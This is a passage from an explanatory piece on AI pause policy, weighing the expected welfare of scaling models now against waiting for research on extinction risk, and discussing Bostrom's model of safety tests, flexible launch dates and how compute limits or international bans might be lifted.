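The earlier example can show how large this value is. Suppose larger models would bring 10 per cent growth and the extinction risk is equally likely to be 10 or 60 per cent. The average risk is 35 per cent, slightly above the break-even point, so society should not scale if it has to decide now. But suppose five years of research would reveal the true risk, while existing systems kept the economy growing at 3 per cent.

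| Course of action | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Scale now | 358 |
| Never scale | 375 |
| Wait five years, then scale only if the risk is 10% | 429 |
| Wait, but the limit becomes permanent | 375 |
| Wait, but a rival scales whatever the research finds | 357 |

The benefit of waiting disappears if governments cannot lift the limit later or a rival makes the decision for everyone. The last figure may be too high, because it assumes the rival is as careful as the country that waited. The benefit would also be smaller if the research were inconclusive, or if researchers could learn about the danger only by building the larger models.

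Bostrom's model with safety tests supports a flexible launch date over one chosen in advance. The tests are imperfect, and decision-makers launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduced the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortened the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raised the risk by 1.5 percentage points. Both outcomes were better than with a fixed date, but a flexible approach requires officials who are willing to lift a limit when the results are good.

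Officials may not be willing to end a pause. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent because, each time the launch date arrives, people will find the danger of launching more vivid than the benefits they are postponing. The people in charge may also tend to be healthy and not very old, so they have less to lose from waiting than a dying patient does.

A limit on training compute is easiest to lift when a leading company adopts it only until a competitor catches up, but such a limit may last only a few months. An international ban could last long enough for researchers to learn much more, and it would make it harder for rivals to pull ahead. It would also be the hardest limit to lift, because no country could show the others the benefits they were giving up. Governments could give the ban an expiry date and require a new agreement to extend it, though it might then lapse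 while the evidence was still unclear.
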